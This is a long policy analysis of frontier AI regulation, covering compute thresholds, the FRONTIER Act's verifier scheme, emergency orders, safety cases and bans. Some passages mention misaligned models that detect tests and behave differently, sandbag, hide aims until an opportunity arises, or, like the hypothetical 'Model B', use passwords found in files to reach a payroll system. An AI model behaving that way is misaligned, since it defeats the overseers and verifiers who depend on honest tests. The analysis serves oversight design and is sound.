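Officials can find out how many arithmetic operations went into training a system even if they cannot see its goals. Developers have to plan this number in advance because it determines how many chips they need and for how long. A law based on it can therefore apply before anyone has used the model. Large training runs are also hard to hide. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 97 days on 30,000 chips. A company could lie about what the chips were doing, but an inspector could check its account against invoices, electricity bills and what employees remember.

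Training compute also roughly tracks capability. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI trends, calls compute a useful proxy because models trained with more of it tend to score higher on benchmarks. Drafters have few alternatives. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) notes that one general-purpose model may write children's stories, legal documents and software, which raise quite different concerns. These uses have mostly technical properties in common, such as the model's size and compute, which are easy to measure but often poor proxies for harm.

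The amount of compute used to train a model doesn't indicate whether it is aligned. Models A and B in the password example could have taken exactly the same number of operations to train. A high count suggests that the model could do more harm if misaligned and more good if aligned. The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its compute limit, even when they are meant to improve alignment, so a developer just below the limit would have a small incentive to skip that training.

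### Where the lines are

Most American bills take their threshold of 10^26 operations from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. The policy analyst Dean Ball and the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan observe in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that no research identifies models above this threshold as especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, mostly defended the threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

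The European Union's main threshold is ten times lower. Article 51 of the AI Act (reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Because this is a presumption, a developer can argue that its model is an exception. In July 2025, experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio were still asking for a rebuttal mechanism, according to the journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2025).

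Several laws add a company-size test, which spares small firms the paperwork. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed its own version in the *Advanced AI Framework*.

| Law or proposal | Training compute above | Size of the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | No condition |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, main duties | 10^26 | At least $500 million in revenue a year |
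| FRONTIER Act, frontier developer | 10^26 | No condition |
| FRONTIER Act, large frontier developer | 10^26 | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
| FRONTIER Act, very large frontier developer | 10^26 | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Anthropic's proposal | 10^25 | In a year, AI revenue above $500 million or more than $1 billion spent on AI research and development |

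Suppose a laboratory spends $12 billion over three years on a model that it keeps for its own use, and earns $100 million from other work. The FRONTIER Act has a revenue condition as well as a spending one. Because the laboratory's revenue is below $5 billion, the Act would not treat it as very large or require an assessment by an independent verification organization. Anthropic's proposal would cover the laboratory on its spending alone. A model used only inside the company is not obviously safer than one on sale, so the revenue condition is hard to justify at that level of spending.

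Anthropic's position has changed. In 2025, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* suggested a cutoff of around $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion in research or capital spending. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it called 10^26 operations an acceptable starting point for the compute threshold but warned that some powerful models might not be covered. Its 2026 proposal lowers that threshold to 10^25 and raises the revenue cutoff to around $500 million, which would cover more models from big companies but exempt some mid-sized companies.

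### How many models are above them

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many models exceed the computing thresholds. In May 2026, CSIS cited Epoch AI data showing three models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about 15 with between 10^25 and 10^26. But Epoch AI's list of models up to mid-2025 has 33 at or above 10^25, and another 22 that might be. It puts GPT-4.5 below 10^26, at 6.4 × 10^25, and Claude Opus 4 above it, at 1.5 × 10^26, though it labels the Claude figure speculative. Developers often don't disclose enough to calculate a model's training compute. In those cases Epoch AI estimates it from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2, which can easily put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

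More than three models have almost certainly been trained with over 10^26 operations, since the three counted include none from Anthropic or Google. Based on its count, CSIS concluded that California's law would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. A regulator that can make developers report their training compute should get a much more accurate count than outsiders can, but until developers have to report it, the public can't easily check a company's claim to be exempt.

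The number of models above the thresholds will also grow. In 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, though its scenarios for 2030 ranged from 61 to 528. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before it gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the unit never grew and all those models stayed in use, each person would have roughly three to nine models to watch.

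### Why a fixed line loses its meaning

Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with fewer operations. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^26/*g*^*t* after *t* years. The requirement falls to 10^25 when *t* = log 10/log *g*, which is about 2.1 years if efficiency triples each year. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, cites an Epoch AI estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 6 to 12 months, which makes *g* between 2 and 4.

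| Efficiency gain per year | Doubling time | Years until 10^26 becomes 10^25 | Operations needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 3.3 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 2.1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 4 times | 6 months | 1.7 | 6.3 × 10^24 |

These rates are averages, and the computing power needed to train a particular dangerous skill may fall at a different rate. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that AI systems may themselves discover more efficient designs, in which case past rates would understate future ones.

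Meanwhile, the largest training runs keep growing, and Epoch AI estimated the rate at 4.6 times a year, or about 21 times in two years. If the largest run today takes 10^26 operations and both trends continue, the largest run two years from now will take about 2 × 10^27, while a model as capable as today's best will need only about 10^25. Legislators will have to raise the line if they want the law to cover only the most advanced models, or lower it if they want to cover every model as dangerous as today's best.

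One reason to raise the threshold is that a hacking skill that alarms people in 2026 may do less damage in 2028, after defenders have used better models to repair their software. CSIS suggests that models trained with 10^26 operations might also go for months without serious incidents, so that concern shifts to larger ones. But this reasoning depends on the type of danger, since defenders can't protect people from a new pathogen as quickly as they can patch a browser.

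Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does after training. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before it answers and does better on many tasks when it has more time. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Epoch AI thinks the small reasoning models in this series probably took less than 10^25 operations to train, which would put them below even the European threshold. A user can give such a model more time, or run hundreds of copies on parts of the same job, without adding to its training compute. A threshold based on training compute therefore doesn't account for how many agents take part in a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

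A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token of text, and generating text takes about two. Suppose a model with 500 billion weights generates a trillion tokens, and a developer uses them to train a student model with 50 billion weights. Training the student takes 3 × 10^23 operations and generating the text takes 10^24, so the total is 1.3 × 10^24 even if the law counts both. The student passes the 10^25 threshold only if the law also counts the large model's own training. But then the law would also cover any small program trained on a frontier model's answers, such as a spam filter.

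An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act included a rule covering distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, probably because of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model. The final text drops the rule, and CSIS points out that other techniques might produce small, powerful models that such wording would miss. European rules on genetically modified crops had a similar gap. They targeted one method of altering DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. Wang and colleagues say the resulting crops may carry comparable or greater risks.

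How to count training compute is also open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the count should include the compute that generates training data, or a failed run that the developer restarts from an earlier point. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, all the compute it runs on might count as training. The FRONTIER Act settles one such question by adding later training to the original run, so a model with 9 × 10^25 operations of initial training and 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning is above the threshold. But under the same sentence of the Act, a student who downloads a very large model and retrains it slightly could count as a frontier developer. Legislators have to choose answers to these questions, and two states with the same number in their statutes could choose differently.

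### Who may move the line

The FRONTIER Act directs the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set each threshold where it best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. But the bill only lets the Under Secretary "increase" the thresholds. Suppose a review in 2028 finds that a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations has the capabilities that worried Congress in a model trained with 10^26. The Under Secretary could publish this finding but couldn't lower the threshold. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* also mentions only increases, so the wording does not look like a drafting mistake.

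The limit sensibly prevents an official from gradually extending a law about a few giant companies to thousands of small ones, and it lets startups plan on remaining exempt. But the bill also restricts its emergency power to frontier models, so the Secretary of Commerce could not use it to suspend a dangerous model below the line unless Congress first passed an amendment. If the worry is an official with too much power, Congress could allow limited reductions in the threshold, or let reductions lapse unless it confirms them. Under the outright ban, the threshold can be raised if it covers too many models to examine, but it cannot be lowered if it misses a dangerous one.

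The EU's rule is more flexible. Article 51 lets the Commission "amend" the thresholds, which includes lowering them. The Commission can also designate an individual model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. This addresses distillation and long reasoning times well, because officials can cover one unusually capable small model without covering every other model of its size.

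So far, the political pressure has mostly been to raise the EU's compute threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi reported in 2025. In February 2026, an internal Commission note made reviewing the threshold one of the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis (*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). The note gave low priority to the criteria for designating models, Bertuzzi reported (*EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, 2026). By April the Commission, which has the power to change the threshold, still had not committed to doing so, although tens of models were likely to cross it within months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

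A draft of California's SB 53 proposed a slower procedure. The attorney general would have had to tell the legislature if smaller developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, and the law could have covered them only if legislators then agreed. Legislators dropped the clause, although Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because a focus on the largest models might give the public "a false sense of security." He was concerned that small, specialized models might be just as dangerous. Epoch AI searched for biology models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none, so a compute threshold at that level would not have covered any publicly disclosed biology model.

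### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than models. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The list of companies that spend this much changes more slowly than the list of their models, and legislators without technical training can follow it. The statute also doesn't need to define when a modified model becomes a new one, because a company would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in any of its systems.

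Some risks also come from the company more than from any single model. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the system that monitors other systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models, a very capable agent that has no dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it. The two together might pose an unacceptable risk even if each alone would not. The law already regulates many financial firms as institutions, partly because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does afterwards.

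A company could try to avoid a spending limit by dividing its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that this would be easy to spot because so few firms work at the frontier, and that courts and banking regulators have long experience with related companies that pretend to be separate. The FRONTIER Act already adds affiliates' revenue and spending together. Deciding which spending counts may be harder. The sample statute counts work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of giving a model broad abilities comparable to a person's, and a company that makes robots or chips could argue for years about how much of its research has that aim.

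The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend far less. If efficiency triples each year, a training run that costs $300 million today will cost about $33 million in two years, even if chips get no cheaper. A firm could then build an equally dangerous model while spending far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. They suggest a large public effort to protect critical infrastructure, and argue that the leading companies would still need special attention because their systems would pose new risks first. That is a good reason to regulate the leading companies, but a weak reason to exempt smaller ones, which could have the same dangerous abilities two years later.

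Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a mixed law, in which a large training run or high spending brings the whole company under supervision. They think this could be a sensible intermediate step, although it would keep some of the problems of counting compute. If either condition is enough to trigger supervision, the mixed law has a clear advantage for a legislature that distrusts both measures, because a developer would have to stay below both thresholds to avoid supervision.

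### Deciding who must be examined

As with the EU's broad definition of systemic risk, mistakes matter less if crossing the line leads only to an examination. Suppose the loss from an examination is one-twentieth of *B*, the loss from blocking a beneficial model. If a line wrongly takes in 30 harmless models, the total loss is 1.5*B* from examining them all, compared with 30*B* from blocking them. Drafters can therefore set a lower line for examination than for a ban. They can't lower it indefinitely, because examiners are scarce and examining harmless models leaves them less time for dangerous ones. The EU deals with this by requiring only technical documentation and a copyright policy for general-purpose models above 10^23 operations, and reserving closer scrutiny for those above 10^25.

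Wang and colleagues would permit technical proxies only as a last resort, when a rule about uses and consequences is impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harm. Requiring examination of very large models passes this test fairly easily, because waiting for a catastrophe is not a practical alternative and an unnecessary examination does little harm.

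Anthropic expects that a threshold based on dangerous capabilities may make sense as the compute needed for dangerous models falls, but somebody has to test a model to find out what it can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a law covers developers only once they discover a dangerous property, they have a reason not to look. A threshold based on company size removes that reason, because a large developer must run the tests whatever it expects them to find. The results can then determine what else the law requires. For smaller developers, a power like the Commission's could fill part of the gap. If outsiders found that a cheap model could break into a well-defended network, officials could order an examination without first proving how much compute its training took.

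## Weighing benefit against risk case by case

After a model is examined, somebody has to decide whether it is safe enough. Legislators can write the threshold into the statute, or they can state a broad aim and let an official, a court or an assessor decide each case. Schuett and colleagues would start with broad standards for frontier AI and turn them into rules later. They suggest a first version as simple as "frontier AI systems are safe and secure."

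The advice depends on regulators and independent third parties closely monitoring how developers comply, perhaps with some regulators working permanently in the developers' offices. It also depends on governments urgently hiring people who can judge what they see there. American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction. It began with detailed rules and became more principle-based from the 1990s, after the rules had failed to prevent accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island. But AI regulators start out knowing less than the industry, whereas early nuclear regulators knew more because the military had developed the technology first.

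How broad a requirement should be also depends on the practice it covers. Schuett and colleagues would already write fairly specific rules for reporting, since governments know roughly which facts to ask for and companies have reasons to withhold some of them. They would make security requirements somewhat broader, because attacks peculiar to AI systems are not well understood, though national security agencies have long experience with sophisticated spies. For model evaluations they recommend a broad duty, perhaps one that requires only "adequate methods", because getting a model to show its full ability relies more on skill than on established science, and a developer's own staff know best which techniques work on its models. This makes sense for capability tests, but the same duty would be harder to meet for alignment tests, because nobody has shown that any method of testing alignment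 is adequate.

Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their advice. The table compares them with the situation now.

| Assumption made in 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Still true, especially of misalignment |
| Many safety practices are new | Still true of alignment tests; less true of safety frameworks and incident reports, which California now requires and New York will require from January 2027 |
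| Developers are best placed to invent safety practices | Mostly true, though UK AISI has run some of the most informative auditing experiments |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Still true, though OpenAI did shelve a model after alignment tests |
| Regulators have limited expertise and information | Still true; the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in August |
| Regulators can judge companies' practices more easily than they can write detailed rules | Doubtful for alignment |
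| Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Probably truer than before, since the leading companies have grown |

Case-by-case review assumes that officials can check a developer's safety argument, which is doubtful for AI but true in many other fields. An inspector who could never design a bridge can check an engineer's calculations, because engineers agree on how to work out the load a beam will bear. There is no accepted calculation for showing that a model is aligned. To judge a developer's argument that it is, an official would need to know how often the developer's tests miss a misaligned model, and the developer doesn't know that either.

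Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if one of their assumptions is wrong. Detailed rules about alignment would not help, since drafters would need the knowledge of alignment that is still missing to write them. But two of the rules they mention as possibilities, a limit on training compute and a list of capabilities that no model may have, don't require anyone to judge alignment.

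### The FRONTIER Act's standard

The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act would put case-by-case judgment into federal law. It would require developers to take precautions good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

Suppose assessors expect a model to bring $20 billion in benefits, and a catastrophe would do $1 trillion in damage. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 2 percent, so an assessor who puts the chance at 0.5 percent would pass it and one who puts it at 5 percent would not. Assessors can narrow the range of estimates for misuse by testing what the model can do and how well its safeguards resist attack. But well-informed people disagree about the chance of catastrophe from misalignment by far more than a factor of ten, and the standard gives assessors no way to choose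 between their estimates.

The standard also compares total benefits with total risk, which leads to odd results. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. A safeguard that costs $100 million and halves that chance would prevent $5 billion in expected losses, but read literally, the standard doesn't require it, because the benefits already exceed the risk. The standard allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. With $200 billion in benefits, the developer could defend an almost 20 percent chance of catastrophe.

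The bill also does not specify what the benefits should be measured against. If last year's model already provides $18 billion of the $20 billion in benefits, the new one adds only $2 billion, and the tolerable chance of catastrophe falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. A regulator should probably specify the baseline, and could do so in one sentence without knowing anything about alignment.

### From a safety plan to an emergency order

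Under the bill, every large frontier developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model is dangerously capable. An outside auditor checks once a year whether the company has followed its plan. The audit requires almost no knowledge of alignment, because the auditor only compares the company's actions with its plan. A company can therefore pass by promising little, as long as the plan meets the government's minimum requirements.

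The very large developers must also retain an IVO, one of the private verifiers that the government would license. An IVO has the harder job of judging whether the plan and the safeguards are adequate, including for models that the company uses only internally. The bill has each applicant for a license propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, along with a way of keeping them up to date, rather than prescribing any itself.

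Before granting a license, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must find that every element of the applicant's plan is adequate to "ensure" that the models it assesses meet the benefit-risk standard. An honest official could hardly make that finding for misalignment, because the error rates of alignment tests are so poorly known. But refusing every applicant would not protect the public, because the duty to retain an IVO begins only a year after the government licenses the first one with capacity to take a client. If nobody gets a license, the largest developers never have to undergo an assessment. An official in this position would probably read "ensure" loosely and license whoever has the best methods available, and the public might then take the license to mean more than it does.

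Once a developer has hired an IVO, it must give the IVO access to unredacted records, systems and staff. The IVO reports to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer can't hide a bad report. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about any problems, and the IVO has another seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough.

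A bad report does not by itself stop a model, however. A developer can owe up to $1 million a day for failing to retain an IVO, denying it access or missing a required response, but the bill lists no penalty for failing the benefit-risk standard. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which could partly fill this gap. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that helped develop the IVO approach and campaigns for it, praised the bill but asked for more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

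If an IVO determines that a model falls short of the standard in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk," it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The 72 hours start at the determination, which may come months after the first worrying evidence. The phrase is also ambiguous. The bill defines it as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, this includes any model that poses such a risk today, even if the harm is years away. A developer's lawyers would reply that "imminent" must mean the harm itself is close. The first reading would cover a model with hidden aims that is waiting for an opportunity, but the second probably would not.

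The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model without a referral. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time. The orders also cover models that someone later trains in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, which closes a loophole in compute thresholds. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on these grounds.

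The 45 days should be enough to establish that a model can break into hospitals or that its safeguards have failed, but probably not to settle whether it has hidden aims. In UK AISI's sandbagging game, investigators spent 240 person-hours on five models and still did worse than guessing. The order must also state what would end it. A Secretary can write "when the developer has repaired the filter", but it is hard to know what condition to set for a model whose alignment is in doubt.

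If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. This burden may be light in practice, because the Secretary or an officer the Secretary designates conducts the hearing, and a federal court can set aside a final order only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. American courts have often deferred to agencies on disputed technical questions. The Secretary also need not act on a referral. When the evidence about a model is ambiguous, the outcome may depend mainly on who is Secretary, much as the approval rate for new national banks rose and fell with the Comptroller's policy.

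### Who has to prove what

In talks that stalled in September, Senate negotiators considered giving developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. They also wanted the government to be able to block a release, though the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The commerce secretary could have demanded proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, or sent government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable".

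American courts often judge care by asking whether a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it prevented. That standard plainly requires the $100 million safeguard, so a duty of care avoids one of the FRONTIER Act's odd results. A court also doesn't need to know the total risk, only how much the precaution reduces it. Experts can roughly estimate that reduction for a lock on the server that holds a model's weights. But they may not know whether a new method of alignment training has made the model behave better or only made it better at recognizing tests, in which case a court can't know whether a careful developer would have used it.

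Judging an AI agent is far easier after something has gone wrong, because a judge can examine records of what the agent did instead of predicting what it will do. Crowell & Moring describe two bills, Hawley and Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act and Trahan's CLAIM Act, that would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents. Such lawsuits could work well for break-ins of ordinary size, but they offer little protection against a catastrophe that no company could pay for.

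Before a new airliner can carry passengers, aviation law requires its manufacturer to show the regulator that the design meets published requirements. For example, everyone in a full cabin must be able to get out within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. Regulators can write such a requirement because they know that fires after a crash kill people who are slow to escape. In June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed testing frontier models in a similar way. For AI, the closest equivalents to the evacuation requirement are tests of whether a model can help make a weapon or whether its safeguards resist a determined attacker, and a regulator could require developers to pass them. A comparable requirement for alignment would need a test that misaligned models fail, but nobody has a reliable one.

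Drug approval resembles the FRONTIER Act's standard more closely, because the U.S. Food and Drug Administration weighs a drug's benefits against its risks. But the agency weighs them for a stated use, such as lowering blood pressure in adults, and the manufacturer must supply evidence from well-controlled trials. A general-purpose model has no stated use, so there is no single benefit to measure. Unlike a drug, a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

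Even good drug trials miss rare harms, as do tests of AI models. Regulators accept this in drug trials partly because a drug injures patients one at a time, and officials can withdraw it when reports start to come in. An AI system might cause a catastrophe without first causing smaller harms that would warn officials.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter, developers of models with systemic risk set and justify their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. They test their models against these criteria and report the results to the EU's AI Office. Loss of control is one of the risks they must examine. The code requires more than a disclosure law would, because a company must argue that its models' risks are acceptable. But the company also chooses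 much of the standard by which officials will judge that argument.

Schuett and colleagues suggest that regulators might require a safety case before a developer deploys a new frontier system. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues (2024) write that a developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it from doing so, or that it can be trusted not to.

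Model B, which uses passwords that people leave in files, can log in to the payroll system, so its developer can't argue that it is unable to. To argue that B can be trusted, the developer would have to show that it won't use a password it finds, which the 1,000 test tasks didn't establish. But the developer could make an argument that doesn't depend on whether B is aligned, by setting up the payroll system to refuse every login from the machine B runs on and showing an inspector that even a correct password fails.

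For a legislature that doubts alignment tests, the main advantage of safety cases is that the law can require a convincing argument without specifying which kind, and an official can reject one that assumes the model is aligned. But arguments from inability and control weaken as models improve. A more capable B might find another machine to log in from, and the engineers who write the safety case have to anticipate that.

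| Approach | Who must persuade whom | If nobody can tell whether the model is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | The Secretary must show adequate evidence of imminent catastrophic risk | The model probably stays in use |
| Senate duty of care, as reported | The developer must show reasonable steps if asked; the burden for blocking a release was unsettled | It depends on what "reasonable" means |
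| Aircraft certification, applied to alignment | The developer must satisfy the regulator before release | The model stays off the market |
| Drug approval, applied to alignment | The developer must satisfy the regulator before release | The model stays off the market |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer must justify its own criteria to the AI Office | It depends largely on the criteria |
| Required safety case | The developer must convince whoever reviews it | The developer must rely on inability or outside controls |

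When the evidence is this weak, who bears the burden of proof matters more than how the standard is worded. Two statutes could both require benefits to outweigh risks and still lead to opposite decisions on the same model, because one allows its release unless the government proves it dangerous and the other blocks it unless the developer proves it safe. A legislature that gives officials a balancing test therefore still has to choose whether models are permitted or prohibited by default.

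### Verifiers and their customers

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, has complained that measurement methods are the least specified part of the verification scheme. The FRONTIER Act directs the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for assessments within 180 days but leaves most of the method to each applicant's plan. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha and colleagues (2024) question whether proposals for licensing and auditing AI are technically and institutionally feasible. They warn that the more concrete a proposal becomes, the more it exposes conflicts between its goals.

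The bill requires an IVO to be independent of the AI industry and to employ people technically qualified to assess frontier models. These requirements conflict because many of the people with that experience work for frontier developers or used to. A strict independence rule would exclude them, while a lax one would let people assess companies they had recently left.

Developers may object that they can't predict the verdict. Obernolte promised that the bill would give them "clear rules of the road," according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But a company won't know what it has to show until it knows which IVO will assess it and by what method, and two IVOs could reasonably disagree. The largest companies can cope with this uncertainty, as Schuett and colleagues assumed, and they can also hire an IVO early and ask.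 But even they can't design a model to meet a standard that nobody yet knows how to measure.

Defenders of the bill say its main strength is that it leaves the methods open. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that writing perfect rules and freezing them won't work because the technology is hard to measure and moves faster than any law. Competing verifiers could instead keep improving their methods, and the government could revoke the license of any whose work doesn't hold up. This is a serious argument, because a test of alignment written into a 2024 statute would not have accounted for how often models now suspect they are being tested, and Congress might have needed years to amend it.

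Fathom's praise deserves some caution because the bill would enact Fathom's own idea. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which employs Nat Purser, also has an interest in more audits. Their argument may still be right, but claims about how well verification will work need independent evidence. Experience with verification is limited so far. The September accord that leading AI executives signed with Trump mentions internal and external safety auditors, AP reports, but it is voluntary.

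Competition improves a product only if somebody can tell good work from bad. Freedman wants verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes, but catastrophes are too rare to reveal much about which verifiers are careful. Suppose two verifiers each oversee five models for five years. One passes models with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per year, and the other passes only models with a 0.1 percent chance. The first verifier has a 78 percent chance of having no catastrophes (0.99^25), and the second has a 97.5 percent chance. Most likely neither will have had one, and the government won't be able to tell that the first verifier passed models that were ten times as risky. The government could learn more from smaller incidents, such as break-ins during tests, because they are more frequent, provided they have the same causes as catastrophes.

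The government could learn faster by testing the verifiers. It could give each one 50 models with planted flaws, mixed with harmless ones, and count the detections and false alarms. A verifier that finds 80 percent of the flaws would catch about 40, and one that finds half would catch about 25, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The bill's general rulemaking powers seem broad enough to let the government require verifiers to take this test to keep their licenses. A bad score would be a strong reason to revoke a license. A good score wouldn't prove that a verifier can detect misalignment, because planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

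A harder problem is that developers choose their verifiers. Only a few companies are large enough to need an IVO, so an IVO with a reputation for strictness could lose a large part of its business. The bill bars payment that depends on the result of the yearly compliance audit, but it leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest to later regulations. Lawsuits would not put much pressure on IVOs either, because they are immune from claims over a catastrophe unless the claim involves death or serious injury and the plaintiff proves willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms would want to vouch for a system that could do billions of dollars in damage without some immunity, but that immunity leaves the threat of losing the license as almost the only pressure on an IVO to be strict.

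Developers who shop for a lenient verifier can get dangerous models approved even if every verifier is honest. Suppose there are five verifiers, each of which misses 20 percent of dangerous models, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them would pass a given dangerous model is 67 percent (1 − 0.8^5). If the developer can find out which one is likely to pass it, the effective detection rate falls from 80 to 33 percent. In the earlier example with 1,000 models and *H* = 100*B*, the total loss rises from 498*B* to about 1,345*B* even if there are no false alarms, which is more than the 980*B* lost by blocking every model.

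Defenders of the bill value variety among verifiers, but that variety also gives developers a reason to shop for the verifier that suits them. If all five verifiers used the same method, they would make the same mistakes and developers would gain little by shopping around, but the government would also learn little from the competition about which methods work.

Congress could keep a variety of verifiers but stop developers from choosing among them by having the government assign verifiers at random and collect their fees from developers. A dangerous model would then have the original 20 percent chance of passing. The bill already lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings. These assessments could serve the same purpose if officials ordered them often and chose the second verifier themselves.

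## Bans, waiting periods and other rules that need no verdict on alignment

Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from picking a lenient one, but it wouldn't make any verifier better at recognizing a misaligned model. Blanket rules make more sense when tests are weak, so legislators may prefer rules that apply to a system whether or not it is aligned. These range from a ban on building the system to a duty to keep its weights secure. Inspectors would have something to check under each rule, but developers would also have some way around it.

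| Rule | What an inspector checks | A way around it | What the public gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | How a system performs against people in many fields | Train it to fail in a few fields | Whatever only such a system could do |
| Limits on chips and training compute | Where the chips are and what they are running | Hidden chips, or training methods that need fewer | Better general-purpose models |
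| Wait before a new model helps build the next | Records of which research jobs used the new model | Describe the work as safety research | Some speed of improvement |
| Duty to be able to shut a model down | A timed drill | Copies that run elsewhere | Service, if officials order a shutdown by mistake |
| Containment during training and testing | Network connections | A contractor's machine that is still online | Practice on the live internet |
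| Security for model weights | Whether hired attackers can steal them | Tighten security only for the inspection | Staff time and money |

### Prohibition

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. According to its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence, and advanced AI development would stop until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. The agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from other systems and the destruction of any superintelligence. Anyone who tried to evade the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means forced dissolution.

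Penalties this severe make the vague definition of superintelligence a bigger problem. An engineer needs to know before starting a training run whether the result will be a crime, but nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. Careful engineers would avoid building anything that might come close to meeting the definition. The sponsors might welcome that, but the ban would then stop more work than its text covers.

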